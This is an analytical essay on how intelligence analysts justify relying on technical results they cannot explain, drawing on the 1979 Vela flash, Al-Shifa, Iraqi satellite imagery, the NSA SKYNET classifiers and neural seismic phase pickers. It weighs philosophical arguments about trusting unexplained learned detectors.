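Early on 22 September 1979 the American satellite Vela 6911, built to detect nuclear explosions, recorded a double flash of light over the southern Atlantic or Indian Ocean. The flash had the pattern of a nuclear explosion, but nobody has yet proved what caused it.

A nuclear explosion in the air flashes twice. The light brightens as the fireball spreads, dims as the expanding shock front cools and hides the hot interior, then brightens again as the front thins and the interior shines through. According to Wright and De Geer, in *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident*, the second peak lasts about 100 times as long as the first and carries 99 per cent of the energy. The timing also gives an estimate of the yield. In the Vela 6911 signal, the dip came after about 5 milliseconds and the second peak after about 53, and the separate estimates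 were roughly consistent and indicated a small explosion.

The satellite had two light sensors, one more sensitive than the other. When both look at the same distant source, a given reading from the first should always come with the same matching reading from the second. A panel of eight scientists led by Jack Ruina, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, plotted one sensor's readings against the other's for this flash and for 12 earlier explosions. The flash's first pulse followed the same track as the explosions, but its second pulse did not. A source very close to the satellite could cause this, because the sensors sat about 30 centimetres apart and had different fields of view. The panel suggested that a small meteoroid had struck the satellite and knocked off particles that reflected sunlight into the sensors.

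Officials heard different conclusions depending on whom they asked and when. *New Evidence on 22 September 1979 Vela Event* (Burr and Cohen, 2016) reports that a panel sponsored by the CIA found in October 1979 that the signals were consistent with a nuclear explosion. The scientist Richard Garwin put the odds at two to one in favour of a test, then joined the Ruina panel and changed his mind. A White House memorandum, *Evening Report* (1979), described the Ruina panel as somewhat sceptical in its second week, because it had found non-nuclear signals that resembled the flash in some respects. By January the panel had concluded that it could not determine the cause. Frank Press, the president's science adviser, who had appointed the panel, wrote that it had given great weight to the lack of corroborating evidence, which had existed for every earlier explosion (Press, 1980, *South Atlantic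 Event*). In June he sent the final report to the director of the CIA with a firmer verdict, that the signal was "probably not from a nuclear explosion" (Press, 1980, *Possible South Atlantic Nuclear Explosion*).

Declassified documents published by a research group, the National Security Archive (2006), show that many officials and scientists rejected that verdict. Jack Varona, a senior official at the Defense Intelligence Agency, called the panel's report a "whitewash". He relied on underwater sound recordings that the Naval Research Laboratory had traced to the area of the Prince Edward Islands, south-east of Africa. The government had reasons to prefer a natural cause, since the main suspects were Israel and South Africa and President Jimmy Carter had just negotiated a peace treaty between Israel and Egypt. Press had also confined the panel to technical questions, including whether the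 signal might be a false alarm. Those circumstances justify some suspicion but do not show that the panel reasoned badly. The laboratory has never published its sound study, so outsiders cannot check Varona's evidence either.

### A comparison that the satellite could no longer provide

The technical case against the panel is stronger than the political one. Wright and De Geer found that the panel had cut off the plots of the 12 earlier explosions where the sensors' background readings began to drift, typically after about 100 milliseconds. Past that point, the sensors' readings diverge for real explosions too. Readings from a French test in 1974 show the same divergence, but later in the flash. If the drift began earlier than usual on an ageing satellite, it could have produced the discrepancy the panel relied on.

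Nobody could test this directly, because the satellite had no recent complete recording of an explosion for comparison. In July 1972 a fault in its memory began to erase the second half of each recording, roughly everything after the first 30 milliseconds. The fault cleared in March 1978, but the only confirmed explosion the satellite detected between then and the flash was too weak to trigger its less sensitive sensor. Vela 6911 had therefore last recorded a complete explosion in June 1972, more than seven years before the flash. Laser checks showed both sensors working normally, but a laser pulse is a single peak lasting about a millisecond, so it could not test the part of the recording in dispute. The Ruina panel's report did not mention the memory fault.

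Wright and De Geer also argue that the flash was unlike the satellites' other unexplained signals, which analysts nicknamed the "zoo". One of their calculations is wrong. Of 83 such signals, 39 were faint enough to resemble the flash and three lasted more than 100 milliseconds. Multiplying the two shares gives 0.017, or about one in 59, but they conclude that a signal with both properties would turn up once in about 5,000. At the rate the satellites recorded these signals, a single satellite would record one with both properties about every 16 years, not every 1,400 as they state. Their comparison of shapes is more persuasive, because they found no other zoo signal in which both sensors recorded two pulses with the timing and brightness of a nuclear explosion.

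The meteoroid explanation also has a gap, because the panel never published a model of the particle cloud it had in mind. Wright and De Geer point out that the sensors faced the Earth from one end of a 26-sided satellite. Only debris from the six solar panels next to them, out of 24, could have entered their view promptly, and most of that debris would have flown away from it. De Geer and Wright's companion article on radioactive traces and underwater sound, *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident* (2018), presents further evidence for a small test. Cohen and Burr also favour a test, though they note in *Revisiting the 1979 VELA Mystery* that the American agencies never reached a consensus. The evidence now leans towards an explosion, but the satellite's recording cannot settle the question without a comparison that nobody can now make.

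### The soil sample from Khartoum, August 1998

In August 1998, about two weeks after bombers attacked two American embassies in East Africa, American cruise missiles destroyed the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, Sudan. Officials defended the choice of target largely by citing a soil sample from the site, which they said contained a chemical used to make the nerve agent VX. Critics disputed the laboratory work, the sampling and the claim that the chemical could have come only from weapons production. The officials stood by their finding, and the dispute was never resolved.

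Each objection concerns a different step in the reasoning. A laboratory may misidentify a compound present in tiny amounts, and a second laboratory could check for that without knowing the first result. Repeating the test on the same jar of soil would not show whether the collector had filled the jar in the right place or whether anything had contaminated it on the way. That takes further samples, from the site and from ordinary ground nearby. Even correctly identifying the compound in soil from the right spot does not show how it got there. If it has other sources, confidence in the measurement does not justify the same confidence that the factory was making a weapon. A decision-maker told only that the soil contained a precursor for VX could easily have treated these three judgments as one.

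### The trucks in the photographs, 2002

In 2002, American analysts saw more trucks than before in satellite photographs of Iraqi sites that they suspected of handling chemical weapons. They took the increase as a sign that Iraq was doing more at those sites, but the satellites were also photographing the sites more often. After the invasion in 2003, searchers found no stockpiles of chemical weapons.

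A made-up example shows the mistake. Suppose trucks consistently visit a depot on one day in five. Ten photographs taken on different days will show trucks about twice, and 25 will show them about five times. An analyst who only counts sightings will think activity has more than doubled, while dividing sightings by photographs gives about one in five both times. The analyst can do this division without knowing how the camera works, but someone has to supply the total number of photographs, including those that showed no trucks.

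Analysts might lack that number because, as the presidential commission on Iraqi weapons wrote in *Collection*, the systems through which they ask for collection are complex and opaque. Coverage also changes for reasons unrelated to the target. The commissioners cited a study of India's nuclear tests in May 1998, which surprised the American agencies partly because the test sites had a low priority while the satellites served military needs elsewhere. Having few photographs may have made a busy Indian site look quiet, the reverse of what happened in Iraq, where more photographs made sites look busier.

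### Where the errors entered

| Case | Doubtful step | Assurance that was missing | Would an explanation have helped the analyst? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf of Tonkin | Interpretation, translation and selection of intercepts | Stated uncertainty; a prompt recall of the warning | Yes: the full wording and filing time would have raised doubts |
| South Atlantic flash | Comparison of an old sensor's readings with earlier explosions | Recent calibration on complete explosions | Only in part: experts with the data still disagreed |
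| Al-Shifa | Sampling, laboratory work or inference from chemical to factory | Independent samples and tests | In part: it could separate the three claims but not verify the soil's origin |
| Iraqi trucks | Counting sightings without counting photographs | A description of how coverage had changed | Yes: one figure would have exposed the problem |

In the Tonkin case the radio operators copied real messages, and in the Iraqi case the satellites photographed real trucks. The errors arose when people turned those records into statements for others and left out the information readers needed to judge them. In the yield dispute the seismometers were also accurate, but the correction was wrong. The instrument that recorded the South Atlantic flash is itself still under suspicion, and nobody has publicly established which step failed in the Al-Shifa case, if any did.

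These four cases cannot show how errors are distributed across technical intelligence. Historians picked them because they were controversial, and some kinds of error are easier to find than others. A translator who changes a word leaves two versions in an archive, as the linguists in the Tonkin case did, while a drifting sensor may leave no recognisable mistake. Handover errors are therefore probably over-represented among known failures.

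These cases show that an explanation is useful only if it concerns the right step. McNamara needed to know that the intercept was a fragment, and the Iraq analysts needed to know how many pictures the satellites had taken. Explaining radio interception or satellite optics would not have helped them. A specialist could have stated either fact briefly in the report without disclosing much about the equipment. The South Atlantic flash is different because scientists on both sides understood how the sensors worked and what the signal should look like, but lacked a case with a known answer recorded under the same conditions.

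### Failures of trust, or checks that worked late?

Someone who distrusts such chains can point out that the reports misled people just when they mattered. In the Tonkin case, the wrong reading of the first intercept spread fastest, and a mistranslation then helped to settle doubts that the sailors had raised. Missiles had destroyed Al-Shifa before outsiders could question the sample. The war in Iraq had begun before it came to light that the count of photographs was missing. Nobody relying on the reports could have recognised the fault from their wording. On this view, an opaque chain can stay wrong indefinitely if its reports are fluent and nobody has a reason to look into it.

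The opposing view is that the errors came to light because the reporting chains had checks. San Miguel had a better reading of the first intercept on the same night, and Phu Bai undercut its own warning within three and a half hours. The NSA kept enough records for Hanyok to reconstruct most of the sequence decades later. The closest thing to a controlled comparison came six weeks after the August incident, on 18 September 1964, when two other American destroyers in the Gulf fired almost 300 rounds at radar contacts and claimed to have sunk as many as five vessels. The military chiefs planned another strike but first ordered a search for wreckage, which found not even an oil slick. Two days later San Miguel sent a Critic warning of an attack that evening, and the NSA corrected it, pointing out that the intercept could equally refer to South Vietnamese raiders. Johnson ordered no strike.

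The September incident suggests that much of the difference lay in how long the decision-makers were prepared to wait. The intercept operators, linguists and radar were of much the same quality in both months. In August Johnson approved the strikes within three hours of the last shot, while in September there was time for a search, which found nothing. This supports the use of checks, but only for decisions that can wait a day or two, since a commander who has to act on a Critic within minutes has only the first reading.

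Some checks came too late to help anyone who had relied on the reports. Hanyok published his study in a classified journal in 2001. According to the National Security Archive, a researcher requested it in 2004 and went to the *New York Times* after learning that senior NSA officials were trying to block its release. The NSA released it in 2005, 41 years after the strikes.

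## The argument from precedent, premise by premise

All-source analysts go on relying on technical reports despite failures like these, and they could hardly do their work otherwise. This suggests an argument for letting them rely on learned detectors in the same way:

1. Analysts justifiably relied on results they could not explain.
2. What justified them was assurance, not understanding.
3. Agencies can give learned detectors the same assurance.
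4. Therefore analysts may rely on learned detectors that they cannot explain.

The conclusion follows only if "assurance" means the same thing throughout, and a learned detector might have some kinds of assurance without the others.

A thought experiment helps to separate them. Suppose an agency has two programs that identify radars from recorded pulses. Testers run both on the same 3,000 recordings of known radars, and the programs give identical labels, 2,940 right and 60 wrong. One, the explained detector, measures a signal's frequency, pulse interval and pulse width, compares them with a signature library and picks the closest match. A specialist can retrace any of its labels in a few minutes. The other, the unexplained detector, is a network that engineers trained on old recordings. They have every weight, but nobody can say why the network labels one signal radar A and another radar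 B. Does an analyst have any reason to prefer a report from the explained detector?

### Which precedents count

Premise 1 is that analysts relied on processing they could not inspect and were right to do so. The first part is well established, but the second is true only for some processing chains. Analysts were right to rely on measured targeting coordinates and on estimates of large Soviet explosions after calibration, but not on the Soviet yields that officials quoted in the early 1980s. For much of MASINT, nobody can say whether they were right, because no central office was evaluating its performance in 1997.

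The argument needs only some cases of justified reliance, so these gaps do not refute it. But an agency that appeals to precedent has to name a processing chain that somebody had tested and compare the detector with it.

Reliance on the older chains would be easier to justify under Alvin Goldman's process reliabilism, which counts a belief as justified if it came from a process that tends to produce true beliefs, whether or not the believer knows that the process is reliable. On this theory, a reader of MASINT reports in 1997 may have been justified in believing them, provided that the laboratories were reliable.

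Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, find this too permissive. They accept that a person can know something by relying on a reliable method without first proving it reliable, but add that anyone who claims the method is reliable must have reasons for the claim. This requirement suits an agency choosing which detector to accept, because the agency cannot base its choice on reliability that nobody has checked.

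### Trust in a person who has the reasons

Premise 2 contrasts assurance with understanding, but much of the assurance behind the older chains came from people who understood them. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, explains why that matters. He asked how people can rationally hold the many beliefs for which they have no evidence of their own, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. He answered that a layperson has good reason to believe a claim if they have good reason to think that an expert has good reasons for it. Although the layperson may be unable to repeat or even follow the expert's inquiry, relying on the expert is still more rational than forming a crude and untested opinion alone.

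Hardwig argues that a chain of such appeals is sound only if it ends with someone who has the evidence, because passing a claim along does not add support for it. *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* disputes part of this, counting the layperson's reasons for trusting the expert as evidence too. On either view, someone at the end of the chain has to know something about the matter itself.

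That knowledge may be spread over many people. Hardwig describes a particle physics article with 99 authors, whose teams measured 300,000 events to find 47 of the kind they wanted. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number. Hardwig suggests that in such cases the group may know the result even though no single member does.

A report from the explained detector fits this pattern. The analyst relies on a specialist, who relies on the operator who made the recording and on whoever compiled the library, and each of them has part of the evidence. With the unexplained detector, the analyst ultimately relies on the people who built, ran and tested the program, and none of them can say why this signal got this label. But the tester has evidence in Hardwig's sense, which covers anything that helps to establish the truth of a claim. A label from a program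 that was right on 98 per cent of similar recordings helps to establish that radar A sent the signal. Read this way, Hardwig's condition holds for both detectors, which supports premise 2.

The detectors differ when the analyst raises an objection. An analyst who knows that the country recently bought several type-B radars might ask whether the signal could have come from one of them. Hardwig holds that a layperson may raise such an objection, but only someone with the expert's competence can judge whether it is a good one. With the explained detector, the specialist can look at the measurements and reply that the signal fits both entries, or that its pulse interval rules out B.

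The tester can say how often the unexplained detector confused A with B across the 3,000 recordings. The network may also attach a score to its label, which is useful if the testers have checked how often labels with that score are right. But the analyst cannot learn from either figure whether anything in this signal points to B. To find out, a specialist has to go back to the recording and measure the pulses. The analyst would then be relying on the specialist, and the detector would have done little more than pick out the signal.

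Responsibility raises a similar difficulty. Koskinen, in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI Based Science*, builds on Hardwig and others to argue that scientists can trust only agents who can take responsibility for their actions and choices, which a program cannot do. An agency can meet part of this worry by making a named official answerable for accepting the detector and for how people use it. But that official answers for a policy, not for a particular identification as a specialist who retraces a label can.

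### Reliability without explanation

Premise 2 could still be true if tests and other outside checks were enough by themselves. Durán and Formanek defend a view of this kind, computational reliabilism. They developed it for computer simulations, which are often opaque in Humphreys's sense. A researcher is justified in believing a result, on their view, if it came from a simulation that gives trustworthy results most of the time. Since nobody can establish this by inspecting the steps, Durán and Formanek look for grounds outside the simulation, and they name four:

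- Verification and validation. Verification checks that the program correctly computes the model its designers had in mind, and validation compares the results with measurements of the world.
- Robustness analysis, which asks whether models built in different ways agree.
- The history of successes and failures with the same techniques.
- Expert knowledge, which they consider weak by itself because experts can be idiosyncratic.

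Their example of robustness is a pair of simulations of an influenza-like epidemic in Italy, one that modelled individual people and one that modelled whole populations linked by travel. The two agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, although the second's estimate of the share of people affected was 5 to 10 per cent higher. The agreement is a reason to trust the timing even if nobody can trace every step of either run.

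Engineers could apply the same check to the unexplained detector by training several networks on the recordings and comparing their labels. Verification is harder to carry over because a simulation's designers wrote down equations that they can defend, while nobody wrote down the network's rule. Testers can confirm only that the software multiplies the weights correctly. Durán and Formanek also admit that each ground for trust must itself be reliable, and that they cannot say where this chain of support ends.

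*Beyond transparency* (2025) extends the theory from simulations to algorithms in general. It argues that justification comes from the methods, measurements, expert skills and research cultures that people use to specify, code and maintain a reliable algorithm. Justification therefore requires more than a good test score. Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, discusses a network that its makers claimed could identify criminals from their faces with about 95 per cent accuracy. He rejects the claim that it is reliable because the makers used no model of what leads to crime and did not connect the result to any body of scientific knowledge. By that standard, two detectors with identical test records may deserve different degrees of trust.

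The philosopher Alex London argues from medicine that demonstrated accuracy can be enough to justify using a tool nobody can explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and they have long used lithium to steady patients' moods although its mechanism remains uncertain. London thinks that careful trials are often more trustworthy than the theories behind them. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much breast tissue as possible from cancer patients because they believed this made the cancer less likely to return, until a series of trials showed that it didn't. A hospital that rejects a more accurate program because nobody can explain it may therefore harm its patients.

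London's conditions are that regulators restrict a program to the task for which it has been validated, and that developers test it on several datasets and look for the limits beyond which it fails. The program should also go through trials against existing practice before adoption and audits afterwards.

Medicine has two advantages that intelligence often lacks. Doctors running a trial can usually find out what happened to the patients, whereas an analyst may never learn which radar sent a signal. Patients also do not try to defeat a treatment, whereas a foreign air force may retune its radars to prevent their identification. London's argument therefore applies best to targets whose true identity is eventually checked and whose owners are not trying to hide them.

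The medical debate is divided. In a 2025 review of it, Blackman finds the case against autonomous black boxes compelling, but not the case against every medical program that lacks an explanation. Having an analyst weigh a label against other reports is closer to the acceptable use than having a system send warnings straight to a pilot.

### An instrument, an expert or something else

The argument from precedent also assumes that a learned detector resembles what analysts relied on before. In *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, Duede (2022) doubts that this holds for deep learning, which uses networks with many layers. He asks what justifies scientists in relying on such networks and compares the networks with instruments and experts.

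Some instruments work through a physical process that makes the reading depend on the thing measured, as when radiation entering a Geiger counter produces an electrical charge. People used litmus to test for acids centuries before modern chemistry explained it, because the physical connection was steady whether or not they understood it. Other instruments, such as simulations, carry out a procedure based on known principles, and users are justified in relying on them because somebody can state those principles and when they apply. Experts are reliable because they have good reasons for what they claim.

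Duede argues that a network fits none of these descriptions. A learned function produces its label, and no physical process in the world fixes that function. Nobody can state the principles the network applies or where they stop working, and it doesn't have reasons the way an expert does. Duede still thinks scientists can be justified in relying on networks, but by a kind of justification philosophers have yet to work out. *AI as an Epistemic Technology* also treats AI as distinctive, because it is designed above all to produce knowledge.

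If Duede is right, the older radar chains are poor precedents for the unexplained detector, though this doesn't show that the detector is unreliable. The explained detector resembles a simulation, since people chose its principles, and the technical analyst who measured pulses by hand was an expert. Litmus is the closest precedent, because its early users knew only that its colour changed with acidity. But acids kept turning litmus red, while the connection between a recording and a radar type lasts only as long as the radars, receivers and their operators stay much the same.

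### What an explanation adds inside the tested conditions

Suppose a new signal comes from the same region, receivers and types of radar as the 3,000 test recordings, and both detectors label it radar A. If the analyst knows nothing else about the signal, the explanation gives no reason for extra confidence, and the analyst should be about 98 per cent confident in either report.

A specialist who knows which measurements distinguish one radar from another can pick out the difficult signals without knowing how the detector works. Suppose that 300 of the test recordings fell where the library's entries overlap, and that 54 of the 60 errors occurred there. The error rate is then 18 per cent in the overlap and about 0.2 per cent elsewhere. Because the overlap is a property of the signals and both programs gave the same labels, these rates hold for the unexplained detector too, and the specialist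 can state in its reports which rate applies.

The explanation does help when an analyst has to combine the label with other evidence. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes this problem in American courts, where some judges receive a score from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates whether a defendant will be arrested again. The score does not depend on how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects many judges don't know this. Without knowing it, a judge cannot tell how far to adjust the score.

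With radars, the danger is that the analyst counts the same fact twice. Suppose nine in ten of the radars at a certain site are of type A. The explained detector uses only the pulse measurements, so the analyst can safely treat the site as separate evidence. The unexplained detector may have learned to recognise the site's receiver from its background noise, and may favour A for that reason alone. If its label seems to favour A by 9 to 1, and the analyst multiplies this by the site's odds of 9 to 1, the analyst gets 81 to 1, or nearly 99 per cent, when the correct figure would be 9 to 1, or 90 per cent.

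Rudin reports a real case of this kind of learning. Researchers found that their network for reading X-rays was using the word "portable" on the image, which identified the type of X-ray machine, not the patient's condition. Testers could check the radar network for the same fault by giving it one pulse with several kinds of background noise, but they would have to think of that test. A specialist can see at once that background noise is not among the explained detector's measurements.

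### What it adds outside them

The detectors agreed on every test recording, but they may use different rules and so could disagree on signals unlike those in the test. Duede points out that training often produces many networks that score equally well in tests but behave very differently in use. Because the networks are opaque, researchers struggle to tell which ones will keep working.

Rare cases are part of the reason. Suppose that 500 unusual types of signal each make up one in 10,000 of the signals an agency collects, so that together they account for 5 per cent of the total. A test on 3,000 randomly chosen recordings would include only about 130 of these types. It would still give a fair estimate of the overall error rate, but no estimate for any of the other 370 types, which may include an unusual radar that the analyst most needs to know about.

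If the agency replaces its receivers, a specialist who knows that the explained detector depends on three measurements can check whether the new receivers take them as accurately as the old ones did. If they do, the old test record still applies. Nobody can list the measurements that the unexplained detector depends on, so the agency has to test it again on recordings from the new receivers. Similarly, if an opponent retunes its type-A radars to a frequency outside the library's range, the specialist can predict, before seeing any errors, that those signals will no longer fit A's entry.

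An explanation prevents such errors only if somebody uses it. Durán cites the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket. Its engineers had reused guidance software from Ariane 4 without adequately checking it against the new rocket's flight. The software tried to store the rocket's horizontal velocity in a format too small for the number, and the rocket broke up about 37 seconds after launch. People had written the code and could have read it, and Durán thinks formal verification would have caught the fault.

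Understanding a program also differs from understanding the world, as Rudin notes. Seismologists could state every term of the Nevada formula, yet it greatly overestimated the yields of Soviet tests. Their understanding helped later, because it let critics identify the wrong constant. A neural network fitted to the Nevada recordings would probably have overestimated the yields by a similar amount, but critics would have had no constant to dispute.

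Humphreys has argued that a single gross error may also justify withdrawing trust in a program, even when the error rate barely moves. Durán replies that users should first find out which ground for trust has failed. For example, a face-recognition program that worked well before the pandemic might misidentify people wearing masks, since testing had shown it to be reliable only for uncovered faces. He suggests running the program again, since the same gross error in independent runs is probably systematic. But rerunning reveals little about a network with fixed weights, which normally gives exactly the same answer each time. To find the cause, the agency would need either to understand the program or to run new tests.

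These difficulties raise an objection to premise 3. If learned detectors fail in ways nobody can foresee, a given test record covers a narrower range of conditions for them than for the older chains, so the same tests would provide less assurance. Whether the objection holds depends on how real detectors fail and how often the older chains surprised their own specialists.

### Rudin's rule and what it costs

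Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should use a black box when an interpretable model performs equally well. By a black box she means a program that is too complicated for any person to understand, or one whose owner keeps it secret. The two detectors in the thought experiment have identical records, so under her rule the agency should choose the explained one. This is hard to dispute, because the agency gives up no measured accuracy and gains a specialist who can answer objections and recognise unfamiliar cases.

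How much the rule matters depends on how often an equally accurate explained detector exists. Rudin thinks one often does when the data consist of measurements that already mean something. On records from Broward County, Florida, a machine-learned list of three rules using only age, sex and past offences was about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. While predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid, Rudin's team found that algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 per cent on a fixed set of data. The team made larger gains by interpreting the results and correcting the data.

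Frequency, pulse interval and pulse width are meaningful measurements of this kind. A detector that works from raw waveforms or images is closer to computer vision, where Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains, although she thinks designers can build some interpretability into such systems. She wrote in 2018 that she had never encountered a high-stakes application that needed a complete black box. Her experience then was mainly in health care, criminal justice, energy and finance, so it is weak evidence about what intelligence agencies need now.

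Agencies may well have to choose between an explained detector and a more accurate unexplained one. Suppose the explained detector is wrong 4 per cent of the time inside the tested conditions and the unexplained one 2 per cent. Outside those conditions, the unexplained detector is wrong 40 per cent of the time, but the explained one only 20 per cent, because a specialist recognises many of the strange signals and withholds the label. The unexplained detector then makes fewer errors as long as fewer than one signal in 11 comes from outside the tested conditions. These figures are invented, but an agency would need real ones to make the choice. Rudin's weaker proposal, that anyone introducing a black box should have to report how accurate interpretable methods are, would supply some of them.

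A common compromise is to keep the black box and add a second program that imitates it in terms people can understand. The black box remains the basis for the decisions, as Boris Babic and his colleagues put it, quoted in HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*. Rudin objects that no imitation can be wholly faithful, since a perfect one would make the original unnecessary. An imitation that agrees with the black box 90 per cent of the time is wrong about it the other 10 per cent. Even an accurate explanation may tell people little. Rudin shows maps of the areas a network relied on in a photograph of a dog, and the map for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute".

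*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies that approximations can still improve doctors' working understanding of a program, make doctors and programs more accurate together, and help doctors justify their decisions. These benefits are compatible with Rudin's objection. An approximation fitted to ordinary radar recordings may help an analyst with ordinary signals but mislead them about a strange one, because nobody has checked whether the approximation matches the network there.

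### The argument that survives

The objections leave a narrower argument standing, provided that premise 3 holds in the revised form given here:

1. Analysts justifiably relied on results they could not explain when somebody had measured the chain's error rate in conditions like those of the case.
2. They did not need to understand the chain themselves, but they depended on specialists who could recognise unfamiliar cases and judge objections.
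3. An agency can measure a learned detector's error rate, and can find other ways to recognise unfamiliar cases and judge objections.
4. Therefore analysts may rely on a learned detector that nobody can explain, under these conditions:
   - People independent of its makers have tested it on enough cases that resemble the present one.
   - The report gives the error rate and the tested conditions.
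   - A check separate from the detector shows that the signal falls within those conditions.
   - The agency keeps the recording, and a specialist can identify the radar from it by another method if the analyst objects.
   - A named official answers for the detector's use and for recalling its results if it proves faulty.
   - No explained detector does the job about as well.

If the separate check shows that a signal falls outside the tested conditions, the label is only a lead for further collection. An urgent warning that goes straight to a pilot leaves no time for a specialist to re-examine the recording, so the pilot can rely only on the measured error rate. The agency has to decide beforehand whether that rate is low enough to act on.

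## Whether learned detectors differ in kind or in degree

These conditions assume that an agency can give a learned detector the forms of assurance that good older chains had. If one of those forms is impossible for learned detectors, the two differ in kind, and more testing, records and staff cannot supply it. If the agency can supply every form, but only with more resources or to a lower standard, they differ in degree.

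Learned detectors should be compared with the processing chains analysts actually used, which included undocumented code and overworked translators, rather than with an ideal chain that specialists understood from end to end. Engineers may find better methods, so calling a detector impossible to inspect can only mean that it is impossible with current methods.

There are six plausible candidates for a difference in kind:

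- Nobody can explain the detector's rule.
- No physical theory predicts where the detector will fail.
- Nothing constrains its behaviour between tested cases.
- Retraining changes every output at once, whereas an edit to a signature library changes one entry.
- No specialist can defend a single result.
- Language models return open-ended text in place of a label or a number.

### Fitted rules in older intelligence work

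Fitting a rule to examples is not new in technical intelligence. Seismologists used regression to fit the yield formula to known explosions. *Understanding AI-Enabled Outputs* (Ellison, 2026), an essay for all-source analysts that has not been peer-reviewed, describes regression as an early form of what is now called machine learning. But the yield formula has two fitted constants, while a modern network may have hundreds of thousands.

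The NSA was fitting classifiers to phone records by 2012. In 2015 The Intercept published *SKYNET*, a set of the agency's slides dated June 2012. NSA analysts had the selectors of seven al-Qaeda couriers and wanted to find other people who used their phones in similar ways. They worked from metadata, which records when and where people use their phones but not what they say. The metadata covered about 55 million selectors that had appeared in Pakistan and had not left the Afghanistan–Pakistan region. The analysts used it to compute 80 features of each phone's behaviour, such as how many network cells the phone had used, since couriers travel more than most people.

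To test a method, the analysts held back one courier, fitted the classifier to the other six and checked how it scored the seventh. They repeated this for each courier. They used random Pakistani selectors to represent people who were not couriers.

The simplest method scored each phone by how close it was to the couriers' average. The next was a random forest, which builds many decision trees from different random parts of the data and combines their votes. The analysts then gave the forest more examples, using only mobile numbers with "interesting" travel patterns from intelligence reports that contained the word "courier".

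| Method | False alarms when the method misses half the couriers | The same rate applied to 55 million selectors |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the average courier | 20% | 11 million |
| Random forest | 0.18% | 99,000 |
| Random forest with extra examples | 0.008% | 4,400 |

The improvement is large, but the figures come from very few cases. In a test on 100,000 selectors, 0.008 per cent is eight phones, and the miss rate is based on only seven couriers. If a classifier misses four of the seven, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true miss rate is about 18 to 90 per cent.

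According to Nextgov's *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016), the data scientist Patrick Ball said the test was worthless if the NSA had trained and tested on the same records. The slides describe holding each courier out of the training data, so that objection seems not to apply. Ball's other criticism is harder to answer. He told SC Magazine, for *Is an NSA algorithm really killing thousands of innocent people?*, that random forests are a good algorithm but the training data were insufficient and unrepresentative and the validation was inadequate.

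The extra examples also raise a problem of circularity. The analysts had selected them partly by their travel patterns, which the classifier also scores, so the lower false-alarm rate may partly reflect the analysts' own idea of how couriers move. The analysts were also encouraged that 21 of the 500 highest-scoring selectors were already tasked, when a random choice would have included fewer than one. This shows that the classifier agreed with the agency's earlier suspicions, but not that those suspicions were right.

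Among phones that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore, the one with the highest score probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. Nextgov points out that he often travelled to conflict areas to report. The classifier may have described his movements correctly, in which case the mistake would be inferring his occupation from them. The older phone chain has a similar weak step, inferring who is holding a phone from a matching number.

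The slides do not establish that anyone chose targets for drone strikes from these scores. In a second presentation published by The Intercept, the courier classifiers are one tool among several, and a "human in the loop" evaluates the travel reports. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt* argues that commanders more likely used such scores alongside other intelligence. It finds no inherent legal difference between a score and an informant's report, since either may be wrong. The NSA's analysts concluded that they were on the right track but that "much remains" to be done.

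### How a neural phase picker works

The slides show only a small part of a secret program. Seismology is a better field for studying learned detectors, because researchers publish the recordings, the software and the human analysts' answers.

Phase picking means finding when a particular wave from an earthquake or explosion reaches a station, usually the P wave or the slower S wave, which shakes the rock from side to side. Conventional software compares the average size of the signal over a short recent period with its average over a longer one, and reports an arrival when the ratio crosses a threshold. This rule is easy to follow, but it works poorly when the arrival is faint or the background noise changes.

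*PhaseNet* (Zhu and Beroza, 2018) introduced a widely used neural network for picking the arrival times of seismic waves. The network takes 30 seconds of ground motion in three directions, with 100 readings a second. For each reading, it gives the probabilities, adding up to one, that a P wave is arriving, that an S wave is arriving, or that there is only noise. The software reports a pick where the probability of an arrival peaks above a chosen threshold, such as 0.5.

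The network learns its rule from human analysts' picks on hundreds of thousands of recordings from northern California. During training, the software penalises the network by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer, so a probability of 0.9 gives a penalty of 0.11 and a probability of 0.1 gives a penalty of 2.30. The software then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the penalty, and repeats this many times. Because analysts' picks are never exact, the right answer is a narrow bell curve around the moment the analyst chose. Zhu and Beroza reported that the network was much more accurate than existing methods and found more of the arrivals.

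### Recordings from unfamiliar places

Those results came from recordings like the ones in the training data. In *Which picker fits my data?*, Münchmeyer, Woollam and colleagues (2021) compared how six neural networks performed on recordings unlike their training data. They used eight collections of recordings, training each network on one collection and testing it on the others.

Networks trained on nearby earthquakes in one region did only slightly worse on nearby earthquakes in another, but they performed poorly on teleseismic recordings, which come from earthquakes thousands of kilometres away. The researchers measured detection by the probability that a network rates a window containing an arrival above a window of noise, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On GEOFON, a collection of mostly distant earthquakes, no network trained on regional recordings scored above 0.75, while networks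 trained on GEOFON itself scored between 0.85 and 0.99.

The researchers suspected that the cause was frequency, because waves from distant earthquakes oscillate more slowly. They tested this by giving networks built for 100 readings a second data sampled at 20 a second. A network receives the readings without the time between them. A four-second cycle sampled at the lower rate takes 80 readings, the same number as a 0.8-second cycle at the higher rate, so the slow wave resembles one from a nearby earthquake. With this change, the best regional network scored 0.908. Timing improved less, and more than a fifth of P-wave picks were often still wrong by over 1.5 seconds.

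Another failure came from the layout of the recordings. In one collection, from the US National Earthquake Information Center (NEIC), the analyst's pick always fell at the same position in the 60-second recording. EQTransformer, a network that takes in the whole recording, learned to output that position and achieved an outstanding score without having to find the wave. PhaseNet could not do this because each of its outputs depends on only about four seconds of data.

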